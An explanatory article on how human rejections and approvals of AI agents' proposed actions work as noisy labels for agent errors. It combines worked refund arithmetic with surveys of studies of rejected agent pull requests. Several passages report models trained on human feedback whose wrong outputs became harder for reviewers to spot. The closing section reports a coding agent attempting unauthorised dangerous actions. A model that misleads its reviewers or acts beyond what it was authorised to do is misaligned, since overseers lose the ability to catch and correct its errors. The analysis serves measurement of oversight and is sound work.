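# Human rejections and edits as noisy labels for AI agent errors

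## What do rejections, edits and approvals record, and how can they differ from the agent's errors?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages. Many companies require a person, the reviewer, to approve, edit or reject some of the agent's proposed actions before it can take them. The software records each proposal and decision in an approval log. When each rejection is counted as a mistake by the agent, the rejection serves as a proxy label, an easily recorded signal that stands in for something harder to observe. The mismatch between such labels and the truth is called label noise.

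Suppose a customer complains to a shop that a parcel came nine days late. The shop's AI agent looks up the order, drafts a $60 refund with a short apology, and waits for a reviewer. The reviewer can send the draft as it stands, change it (to $40, say, or to a warmer apology) or reject it. Refunds are a natural place for human review. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI's guide lists large refunds among the high-risk decisions that an agent should hand to a person.

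What the log records depends on the software. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a software library for building agents, describes an approval step where the reviewer can answer "approve", "edit" or "reject", plus a fourth answer, "respond", for questions the agent asks the person. A rejection may include a message giving the reason, but the message is optional, so a log can consist largely of rejections without reasons. Developers also choose which answers to offer. In the documentation's example, a database command can be approved or rejected but not edited, so a reviewer who wants to change one date has to reject the whole command. If editing were allowed, the log would record the same opinion as an edit.

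Many actions never reach a reviewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions without asking, notify the user of medium-risk ones, and wait for a decision only when the risk or cost is high. A rejection rate therefore describes only the proposals selected for review. If the shop stops sending small refunds to its reviewers, the rate will probably change even though the agent has not.

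The log is attractive as an error count because reviewers make these decisions anyway, so the labels take no extra work, arrive continuously, and concern real customers rather than an invented test. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) use such labels at Meta, where engineers merge or abandon the code changes that an agent submits. They note that labelling by hand takes a lot of work and that the labels go stale whenever the agent changes. They also warn that an abandoned change can mean several things. Most of the abandoned changes in their data had never been up for code review, and many of these were drafts that the team running the agent had dropped beforehand. Among those that did reach a reviewer, the comments sometimes show that the change was a duplicate, that a later change had superseded it, or that a clean-up bot had closed it as stale.

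### Wrong by which standard?

A true error is a proposal that a careful judge with all the relevant facts would call wrong by a standard written down beforehand. The standard has to come first because "wrong" can mean several things, and a rejection alone doesn't show which one applies. In the refund case, the shop's policy may cap goodwill refunds at $50, so the $60 draft breaks the instructions but does little harm. Or the policy may allow $60, but the customer has claimed for eleven late parcels this year, so the draft follows the instructions and does harm. Or the draft may be within policy and harmless, and the reviewer would rather have sent a voucher.

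People also change their standard for a correct result while supervising an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. One task was to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six but accepted the result as "probably good enough". Another task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations (the average price, the maximum, weekends only), so no single answer could have satisfied all three. Several people added to their request after seeing what the agent had produced. A sample of twelve people from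 one firm is too small to show how common such cases are, but in these cases inspecting the agent's output can't settle whether it erred until somebody has said what it was supposed to do.

A team can coherently define an error as whatever reviewers reject, but the log then contains no information about errors. Under that definition, reviewers catch every error and never raise a false alarm, even if they decide at random.

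The definition also requires all the relevant facts, such as whether the parcel was really late, and the reviewer and the log may both lack them. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which treats people's interventions as labels for agent failures, takes its measurements in a toy environment for a related reason. The agent there receives a one-line task and three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. The researchers wrote the requests, so they know which ones are ambiguous, and records of real agents almost never include that information.

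### A thousand refunds

Suppose that the agent drafts 1,000 refunds in a month and that 50 of them are true errors. The error rate, π, is the share of proposals that are true errors, here 5%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that reviewers can only approve or reject. They reject 40% of the true errors, which is the catch rate, s, known in medical testing as sensitivity. They also reject 2% of the sound proposals, which is the false-alarm rate, f. Where reviewers can edit, an edit that repairs the error also counts as a catch.

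| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound proposals | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

The log records only the bottom row. Only 20 of the 39 rejected drafts were errors. Reviewers also rejected 19 good drafts and let 30 errors go out to customers. A team that used the 39 rejections as its error count would be only 11 below the true count of 50, but that is luck, because the two kinds of reviewer mistake partly cancel.

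The rejection rate, r, is the share of all proposals that reviewers reject. It has two parts. A proposal is a true error with probability π, and reviewers then reject it with probability s; or it is sound, with probability 1 − π, and they reject it with probability f. Adding the two gives

r = πs + (1 − π)f

and in the example r = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.020 + 0.019 = 0.039. The precision of rejections is the share of rejected proposals that were true errors. It is the first part of the sum divided by the whole:

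precision = πs / r = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, about half of the rejections fall on good work, because sound proposals outnumber errors nineteen to one. Raising f by one percentage point adds 9.5 rejections a month, while raising s by one point adds only 0.5. Real reviewers can raise false alarms more often than those in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers would reject 22 of the shop's 50 errors and 95 of its 950 sound drafts, so the precision of their rejections would be 19%.

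Precision also depends on the standard used to define an error. Suppose that 15 of the 19 false alarms were drafts within policy for which the reviewer would have preferred a voucher. If the team's written standard counts only breaches of policy as errors, precision is 20/39, or 51%. If it also counts drafts where a voucher would have served better, precision on the same log is 35/39, or 90%.

### Many error rates fit one log

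A team that knows r has one equation with three unknowns in it. Very different months can produce the same number of rejections:

| True errors in 1,000 | Catch rate s | False-alarm rate f | Errors caught | Sound proposals rejected | All rejections | Precision | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 3% | 9 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 23% | 1 |
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 51% | 30 |
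| 120 | 20% | 1.7% | 24 | 15 | 39 | 62% | 96 |

An agent with 10 errors and sharp but fussy reviewers leaves the same log as an agent with 120 errors and lax reviewers, even though one bad refund reaches a customer in the first case and 96 do in the second. The formula also allows much more extreme values. With 500 errors, a catch rate of 5.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, reviewers would reject 29 errors and 10 sound drafts, which is again 39 rejections. Nobody would believe these values, because of what people already know about refund desks, but the log alone doesn't rule them out.

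More data of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the rejection rate r but does not narrow down π. Chance alone moves the rejection rate by about 1.2 percentage points either way in a log of 1,000 proposals, and by about 0.12 points in a log of 100,000.

Reviewing the rejected pile more carefully would help the team a little. If a second review finds that 20 of the 39 rejections were true errors, the month had at least 20 errors. Any others are in the approved pile, which nobody has rechecked. Precision alone can also mislead, since in the table it is highest for the agent with the most errors.

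A real log also records details such as the amount of each refund, the product and the time of day, but the pattern of rejections across them does not determine the error rate. Suppose reviewers reject 2% of small refunds and 5.8% of large ones. If s = 40% and f = 2%, no small refunds and 10% of large ones are wrong. If s = 20% and f = 1%, the same rejection rates mean that about 5% of small refunds and 25% of large ones are wrong. Each new group of proposals adds one equation and one unknown, its own error rate, so the team always has two more unknowns than equations. It can conclude that large refunds are wrong more often than small ones only if reviewers treat both alike, and they may well treat large sums differently.

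Statisticians who study learning from mislabelled data have reached the same conclusion in more general settings. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reports the result in its title for the simpler case, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. The problem is harder when that chance can also depend on the item's features. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives two different arrangements of the true labels that produce exactly the same observed data. Assuming a particular mathematical form for the noise avoids this ambiguity, but small departures from that form can change the estimated noise rates a great deal. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove limits on learning from such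 data and infer that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions. All three papers concern training classifiers, which is more ambitious than finding a single rate, but they point to the same remedy the shop needs, which is to get some information about s and f from outside the log so that the team can solve the formula for π.

### Comparing months and agents

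A team may not care about the absolute number of errors. It may only want to know whether this month was better than last month, or whether one agent is better than another. For that purpose it helps to write the formula as

r = f + π(s − f).

While s and f stay constant, the rejection rate r rises and falls linearly with the error rate π. Comparing rejection rates then shows whether the error rate rose or fell, but not by how much. If the error rate in the example doubles from 5% to 10%, the rejection rate rises by only about half, from 3.9% to 5.8%.

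The line slopes upward only if s is greater than f, meaning that reviewers reject errors at a higher rate than good work. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the corresponding condition for classification, that the probabilities of mislabelling a positive item and a negative item must add up to less than 1. In an approval log these probabilities are 1 − s and f, so their sum is below 1 exactly when s exceeds f. If reviewers approve everything, s and f are both 0, and the log contains no rejections whatever the agent's error rate.

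The share of errors that reviewers catch (s) and their false-alarm rate (f) are unlikely to stay constant. If the error rate doubles in December and the reviewers, with twice the usual queue, catch 20% of errors instead of 40%, then r = 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 3.8%, slightly lower than in November. If a stricter reviewer joins and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, this adds 9.5 rejections a month, as many as 25 additional errors would have added under the old team. A new policy, a redesigned screen or a different rule for which refunds go to review can also change s or f, and the totals won't show that this has happened. The comparison is safest over a short period, with the same people reviewing the same kinds of proposals under the same workload, but it still assumes that the agent's errors have stayed as easy to spot as they were.

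Agents rarely face the same reviewers, so their rejection rates can differ even when their error rates are similar. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,799 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. The projects rejected 46% of Devin's requests and 29% of OpenAI Codex's, so Devin would look much worse if every rejection counted as an error. In a sample of the rejections, however, the study found an evident agent failure in only 24% of Devin's 153 and 48% of Codex's 113. The other requests were, for example, duplicates, inactive, or closed without explanation. Applying these percentages to the rejection rates gives visible failures in about 11% of all Devin's requests and 14% of Codex's, which reverses the order. If every unexplained closure were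 also due to an agent failure, the figures would be nearly equal, at 25% and 24%. None of these figures include faulty code that the projects merged.

Peralta and colleagues link the contrast partly to the projects. The kinds of rejection and review common for Devin's requests are consistent with projects that have stricter automatic checks, several rounds of review and firmer rules for contributors. A ranking of agents by rejection rate therefore partly reflects the projects where people used them.

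### When mistakes look right

The catch rate also depends on the agent. Suppose the shop installs a new version that makes as many errors as before, 50 in 1,000, but the errors are more plausible: the amount is wrong by a few dollars, the apology is fluent, and the draft cites a clause of the policy that does not apply. Reviewers now catch 20% of the errors instead of 40%. They reject 10 errors and the usual 19 sound drafts, so the rejection rate drops from 3.9% to 2.9%. More bad refunds reach customers, 40 instead of 30, but anyone who reads rejections as a count of errors would conclude that the new version is a quarter better. Even if the new version made 60 errors, a 20% catch rate would produce only 31 rejections, still fewer than the original 39.

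Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a shift of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model standing in for the people. In one task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. After the model was trained this way, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share of correct programs had hardly risen. On problems that the model failed both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the earlier version's wrong programs and 47.9% of the later version's. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort. The later version's wrong programs could pass every test a student thought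 of, whereas the earlier version's usually failed the first.

In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the paper's code and found that the models lacked necessary information during training. In the paper's other task, answering questions about long stories, the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the effect the paper had reported disappeared. They repeated only one of the paper's settings, and without the human evaluators. For programming, they found that the software had truncated roughly a third of the problem statements, but they report no corrected training run.

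The dispute is about whether ordinary training produces models whose errors are harder to see. The original experiment now looks like weak evidence that it does, though the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive in this direction. The argument about rejection rates in approval logs depends only on whether similar reviewers can approve wrong outputs from two versions of a model at different rates. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment did so, whatever caused the difference between the programs.

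### Noise that depends on the proposal

The 40% rate used so far is the same for every true error. Researchers call label noise class-conditional when, as here, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class, in this case error or sound. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts this with instance-dependent noise, where the chance varies with the particular item, for example with how difficult it is. If the noise in an approval log is instance-dependent, s and f are averages over many different proposals rather than constants. Reviewers will rarely approve a $6,000 refund that should have been $60, but they will usually approve a $62 refund that should have been $60. False alarms vary too, since a correct $900 refund for a broken camera is more likely to alarm a reviewer than a correct $9 refund.

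The simpler assumption can fail badly on real data. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested it on Clothing 1M, a collection of a million pictures of clothes with unreliable labels. If mislabelling depended only on the type of garment, nothing else in a picture would help predict whether its label was wrong, and they estimated that any model's predictions would differ from the labels on at least 38% of the pictures. They trained a network on half a million pictures, and its predictions differed from the labels on only 16% of the rest. The wrong labels must therefore be related to something else visible in the pictures, which the network had learned.

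Reviewing refunds is quite different from judging pictures of clothes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Their participants missed small but consequential errors: when the agent could not find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it, only three of the six people affected noticed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests the effect of severity more systematically, but with AI reviewers, using scientific papers with planted errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. Almost every system found more errors as severity increased, though the strongest still caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest. Severity probably affects human reviewers too, but the size of the effect may differ.

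Suppose 30 of the shop's 50 errors are blatant and 20 are subtle, and reviewers catch 60% of the blatant errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 18 blatant errors and 2 subtle ones, which is 20 of the 50, or 40%. These totals are the same as before, but two things have changed.

The catch rate depends on the mix of errors. If the next version of the agent makes 10 blatant errors and 40 subtle ones, the same reviewers, working just as hard, catch 6 of the blatant errors and 4 of the subtle ones. Their catch rate halves to 20%, which is how the more plausible agent described above could lower its rejection rate. A catch rate that the shop measured on the old version would be wrong for the new one.

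The errors in the rejected pile also no longer resemble the agent's errors as a whole. Eighteen of the 20 caught errors are blatant, compared with 30 of all 50, and 18 of the 30 missed errors are subtle. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that even perfect selection of the correctly labelled items in training data would leave a distorted sample, because the hard cases would be missing. Suppose the shop studies its rejections and fixes the agent so that it stops making blatant errors. Twenty subtle errors remain, of which reviewers catch 2, and some 20 false alarms bring the total to about 22 rejections. Rejections have nearly halved, and the agent has improved, but a team that still assumed a 40% catch rate would estimate that about 4 errors remain, when there are 20.

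In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue, without measuring it, that the same sorting will occur on a larger scale wherever developers train agents for human approval, because the mistakes that survive training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI safety research, where they think an undetected mistake may come to light only after it has done great damage. They grant that in most fields, later work or the behaviour of the finished system reveals many missed errors. A refund desk is somewhere in between, since a customer who receives too little will often complain again, but hardly anyone reports a refund that was too large.

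## When a reviewer rejects an agent's work, how often was the agent wrong?

In the refund example, 51% of rejections fell on true errors, but that figure follows from invented catch and false-alarm rates. To measure the precision of real rejections, researchers have to find out why people rejected each proposal. The best public evidence comes from pull requests that coding agents open on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. A project's maintainers either merge the proposed change or close the request without merging it. The discussion and automatic test results usually stay public, so researchers can look for the cause of a rejection.

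### Reading 353 rejections

Peralta and colleagues, whose figures for Devin and Codex appear above, started with 11,048 closed requests from projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). They removed 1,249 that no person had commented on, which left 9,799. The projects had merged 6,179 of these and rejected 3,620. The researchers then sampled 353 of the rejections, and two annotators independently read each one.

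They counted a rejection as an agent failure when tests or other automatic checks had failed, or when a reviewer had written that the change did not work. There were 126 of these. Another 110 had a cause in the project's workflow: for example, the request duplicated another one, a later change had replaced it, or it had sat idle. For the remaining 117, the annotators found no reliable sign of the reason in the comments, the checks or the way the request ended. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90. (On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.)

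The precision of these rejections depends on what one assumes about the 117 unexplained cases:

- If none of them was an agent failure, precision is 126/353 = 35.7%.
- If all of them were, it is (126 + 117)/353 = 68.8%.
- Leaving them out gives 126/236 = 53.4%.

Sampling error could move each figure five or six percentage points either way. The middle figure leaves out unexplained closures, which Peralta and colleagues recommend either excluding or treating separately. It is a good estimate for all rejections only if agents failed as often in the unexplained cases as in the explained ones, and nobody has checked that.

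The figures of 35.7% and 68.8% are not strict limits, because the categories record why a request closed rather than whether its code was right. The upper figure assumes that the code was sound in all 110 requests with a workflow cause, but a maintainer who closes a duplicate may never look at its code, which could contain a bug. The lower figure assumes that every failed check was the agent's fault, but *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) describes cases where the project's own testing infrastructure had broken down and stopped the agent from landing its fix.

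The figures also describe agents that are no longer current. The requests come from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they date from January to July 2025. Duplicates and idle requests have little to do with how well an agent writes code, so rejections could have lower precision for a better agent. If visible failures halved and nothing else changed, the lowest figure would fall from 35.7% to 63/290, or 22%.

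### Four agents compared

The calculation that reversed the order of Devin and Codex above also works for Copilot and Cursor.

| Agent | Rejected / all requests | Rejection rate | Rejections read | Agent failures | Unknown cause | Visible failures, share of all requests | Same, if every unknown was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 1,567 / 3,380 | 46.4% | 153 | 37 | 47 | 11.2% | 25.5% |
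| OpenAI Codex | 1,155 / 3,989 | 29.0% | 113 | 54 | 40 | 13.8% | 24.1% |
| Copilot | 590 / 1,429 | 41.3% | 57 | 19 | 21 | 13.8% | 29.0% |
| Cursor | 225 / 788 | 28.6% | 22 | 15 | 6 | 19.5% | 27.3% |

The figures in the last two columns are calculated from a stratified sample, and Peralta and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that each agent's rejections in the sample are a random draw from all its rejections. The fifth agent, Claude Code, is missing because the sample contains only eight of its rejections.

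The gaps between Devin and Codex in the last two columns are not firm evidence about which agent is better. Sampling error alone gives the 2.6-point gap in visible failures a margin of about 4 points either way. It is much clearer that the 17-point gap in rejection rates shrinks to almost nothing. Cursor has the lowest rejection rate of the four agents and the highest rate of visible failures, but that is based on only 22 rejections.

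Projects also differ in how they handle flawed requests. Some repair and merge work that others would reject, so similar flaws can lead to either a merge or a rejection. The same researchers read 364 merged requests. In 28 of them, the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer had added corrections before merging. These repairs occurred in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but in only one of Codex's 167. They mostly concerned missing tests, settings for the automatic checks or the project's conventions, rather than what the code was meant to do.

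### Duplicates, silence and distrust

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sorted 562 rejected pull requests from AIDev by the main reason for rejection. The largest group, 228, were closed without any meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated work in other requests. The code was at fault in 133, of which 99 failed the project's automatic build or tests, 19 were incorrect and 15 were incomplete. In 13 more, the agent had not followed a reviewer's instructions or had raised licensing problems. The remaining 46 were mostly unwanted features or requests without any working content.

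If the 133 and the 13 count as agent failures, precision is 26% if none of the 228 unreviewed requests was faulty, 67% if all of them were, and 44% if they are excluded. Peralta and colleagues' corresponding figures were 36%, 69% and 53%. This similarity is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies would be, because both samples come from the same collection and may overlap.

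In every study, some rejected requests duplicated other work. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours reading 326 unmerged bug fixes, or roughly 18 minutes each. The fixes most often went unmerged because tests failed or another request had already solved the problem. Projects also reject human developers' requests in favor of other solutions. Nakashima and colleagues examined 109 rejected requests from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. The project had chosen a different solution in 9.2% of the agents' cases and 15.6% of the humans'.

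Some rejections involve no reviewer. In the same sample, 32% of Devin's rejections were due to inactivity, and Devin has a feature that closes its own idle requests. Devin closed one with the comment "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days." An approval log that counted this as a rejection would record a judgement that nobody had made. Sixteen of the 545 agent requests were experiments that were never meant to be merged, including one whose author wanted to see how Copilot would handle a problem.

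An agent can also fail to produce anything to judge. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* attributes 23 rejections to the company providing the agent. In one, Copilot had reached its limit on model requests. A user would reasonably call this a failure, but retraining the agent to write better code wouldn't prevent it. *VeeReview* (2026) gives that study's sample as 306 unmerged pull requests and concludes that most of the reported rejections had little to do with testing or checking the code.

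Size and distrust seem to be reasons more specific to agents. Eight of the 545 agent requests were too large to review, and none of the 109 human ones were. Whether an oversized request is an error again depends on the standard, because every line may be correct, yet a team could reasonably require changes that a person can check. Distrust of AI-written code was the stated reason for only one of the 545. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found one case, among 92 rejected requests from Claude Code. Distrust may well be more common, because a maintainer who distrusts such code can close the request without saying so.

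Maintainers usually give no reason for rejecting an agent's work. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69% of the agents' rejections, and Watanabe and colleagues found none for 59 of 92. Nakashima and colleagues also found no explanation for 62% of rejected human-written requests, so silence seems to be mainly a habit of maintainers rather than a sign of especially bad agent work. The share varies by study and by agent. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 39% of the rejections had no explanation, but for Codex the share was 56%.

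The studies disagree about how often the code was at fault. Watanabe and colleagues attribute only 4 of their 92 rejections to technical shortcomings, and Nakashima and colleagues found bugs or broken compatibility in 6 of 545. Peralta and colleagues found agent failures in more than a third. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group accepted as evidence. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the review discussion, while Peralta and colleagues also accepted a failed automatic check. If a maintainer sees the tests fail and closes the request without commenting, Nakashima and colleagues would record an unknown cause and Peralta and colleagues would record an agent failure. Failed builds and tests account for 99 of the 146 failures in the sample of Ehsani and colleagues, so the decision to count failed checks could by itself change the result considerably.

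Assigning reasons also takes practice. When two researchers on Ehsani's team first labelled 50 requests separately, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their disagreements and revised the categories. Watanabe and colleagues started at 0.49. A team that asks one busy employee to sort a month's rejections by cause can expect the labels' reliability to be closer to that of these first attempts.

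Watanabe and colleagues compared agent-written requests with human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. The projects rejected 92 of 567 agent requests and 51 of 567 human ones. If the ordinary hazards of submitting code, including ordinary mistakes, would have led to 51 rejections in either group, they would account for more than half of the agent rejections. The remaining 41, or 45%, would be due to something about agent-written requests. That 45% isn't an estimate of precision, since the 51 can include agent errors too and the 41 may include requests that were oversized or merely distrusted.

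### When reviewers leave comments

One finding appears to point the other way. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, reports that Hindi and colleagues used a language model to classify rejected agent requests. They found that functional failures, where the code doesn't do what it should, dominated among requests with review comments, and that most rejected requests had no inline comment (one attached to a particular line of code).

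Selection could produce this pattern, because reviewers have more reason to comment on a specific line when they spot a bug than when they close a duplicate. If 30 of 100 rejections were functional failures, and reviewers left inline comments on 60% of those but only 10% of the other 70, they would comment on 18 failures and 7 other requests. Failures would then make up 72% of the commented rejections but only 30% of all rejections. These numbers are invented, but a minority cause can dominate the commented cases even when the comment rates are not extreme.

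The published findings fit this explanation fairly well. Peralta and colleagues also found slightly more agent failures (126) than workflow causes (110) among rejections with a visible cause. Their filter required a human comment somewhere in the discussion, a weaker condition than requiring a comment on the code.

A rejected request may also contain a complaint about correctness that did not cause the rejection. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared comments on 483 rejected and 2,035 accepted agent requests. Features and functional correctness were the main concern in both groups. Accepted requests received about 6.0 comments each and rejected ones about 5.3, so plenty of criticised work was still merged. The clearest differences were in less common themes such as security, which was a dominant theme in 5.6% of rejected requests and 3.1% of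 accepted ones.

Selection may still not be the whole explanation. Hindi and colleagues used a language model to assign causes, while the studies above used human readers and different categories. Testing this would require applying one set of categories to both commented and uncommented rejections. The uncommented rejections might even contain more failures, if maintainers don't bother to explain what is wrong with hopeless code. The danger for a team reading its own log is that the rejections with reasons are the easiest to study and probably unlike the rest.

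### Good patches, reviewed again

All of these studies start with rejected work and examine why it was rejected. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead gave maintainers work that an earlier review had already accepted. Four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. Mixed in with these were 47 patches that people had written for such problems and that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told who had written each patch.

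The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. If a past merge shows that a patch is sound, they rejected about 32% of sound work, which is the false-alarm rate f. With 47 patches, the range from sampling error alone is roughly 20% to 46%.

A rate that high greatly lowers precision. Suppose a coding agent gets one patch in five wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, they reject 18 of the 20 wrong ones and, at f = 32%, about 26 of the 80 correct ones. Only 41% of the rejected patches are then wrong.

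There are several reasons not to take the 32% at face value, and they do not all point in the same direction:

- The maintainers worked without the automatic tests and style checks they normally rely on. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they could not run any themselves, and an unsure reviewer may ask for changes to be safe.
- The problems were old, and projects change their standards. A patch that met the rules when the project merged it might break today's rules, in which case rejecting it now is not a false alarm by today's standard.
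- METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests in the patches. That removed one ordinary ground for rejection, and some maintainers may also have recognised a patch that their project had merged. Both would make 32% too low.
- The maintainers earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to find something to criticise.

The most important qualification is that the maintainers who rejected the disputed patches considered most of them nearly good enough to merge. Maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes, and they also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored 80% or more. If only patches rated below 80% count as real rejections, the false-alarm rate is about 15% instead of 32%, and precision in the example above rises from 41% to 60%.

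In ordinary review, the author can respond to the reviewer, which was not possible with these patches. That probably helps explain why only 9% of the human-written pull requests in the study by Watanabe and colleagues were ultimately rejected. The appropriate false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether the log records a reviewer's first reaction to a draft, as in METR's test, or the final outcome after the author had a chance to revise it. The 9% figure is a closer match for final outcomes, though it also includes rejections of faulty work.

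METR uses the 68% as a baseline and divides the AI models' acceptance rates by it. Even after this adjustment, it estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for broken functions and others for verbose code or departures from the project's standards. A team that defines an error as code that fails to solve the problem would count only the broken functions. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the adjusted figure is weak evidence about current models. Better models will not fix the problem with the 68%, though, because it comes from the reviewers.

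### Overrides with a known outcome

In code review, researchers usually have to infer from comments or failed tests whether the agent was wrong. Economists have studied settings where they can later observe the consequences of overruling a recommendation.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three groups by score, but managers could overrule it. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone from a lower group while an applicant from a higher group was not hired. Managers often made exceptions. Relying on the test lengthened new employees' average stay by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made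 more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Their evidence is about averages, so it doesn't show that any particular exception was a bad decision. An exception could be an improvement, because a manager who meets an applicant may notice something the test misses. The time an employee stays is also only one measure of a good hire.

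Bail decisions are a closer parallel to an approval log, because a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation about a particular defendant and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The data come from one American city and start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

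A reviewer who rejects at random is as likely to reject a sound proposal as a faulty one, so in the notation used for the refunds, s = f, and the precision formula πs / (πs + (1 − π)f) reduces to π. In the shop, where 5% of drafts are wrong, 5% of this reviewer's rejections would be right, and a team could learn nothing about the agent from them. A skilled reviewer's rejections might be right most of the time, but the log adds both reviewers' rejections together, and the total doesn't show which came from whom.

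A person's disagreement with a system is weak evidence against the system, even when the person is an experienced professional making a serious decision. This also holds for agents, but the percentages do not carry over. Judges and managers have to predict how a person will behave, and nobody can look up the answer when they decide. A reviewer of code can run it, and a reviewer of refunds can check the order and the policy, so their rejections should be more accurate, at least when they have time to check. An agent's errors may also be of a kind that people notice easily, such as an invented order number.

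The bail study also has to deal with missing outcomes, which affect approval logs too. Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, and a rejected refund is never paid, so no complaint or unexpected loss can reveal whether it was sound. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods for outcomes that are visible only in some cases. The hiring study compares managers who had similar applicants, and a shop could likewise compare reviewers who handled similar refunds.

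Suppose the shop assigns refunds at random to two reviewers, 1,000 each, so that each receives about 50 true errors. The first reviewer rejects 39 drafts and the second rejects 69. If the shop later learns of 30 errors among the first reviewer's approvals and 20 among the second's, the stricter reviewer caught about 10 more errors with 30 more rejections, so only about a third of the additional rejections were justified. If it learns of 30 errors among each reviewer's approvals, none of the additional rejections were justified. Chance could easily produce a difference of 10 errors in a single month of data, so the shop would need a longer period. It would also need a way to find errors that customers have no reason to report, such as refunds that were too large.

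## How many agent errors do reviewers let through?

An approved error looks the same in the log as approved good work. Someone would have to recheck all 961 of the refund desk's approvals to find the 30 errors among them, about one in every 32.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a collection of only 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, attempted in real sessions without the user's authorisation. An employee denied each action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the collection leaves out any action that an employee approved and nobody flagged. Dividing the denials by 52 would therefore overstate the share of such actions that reviewers catch.

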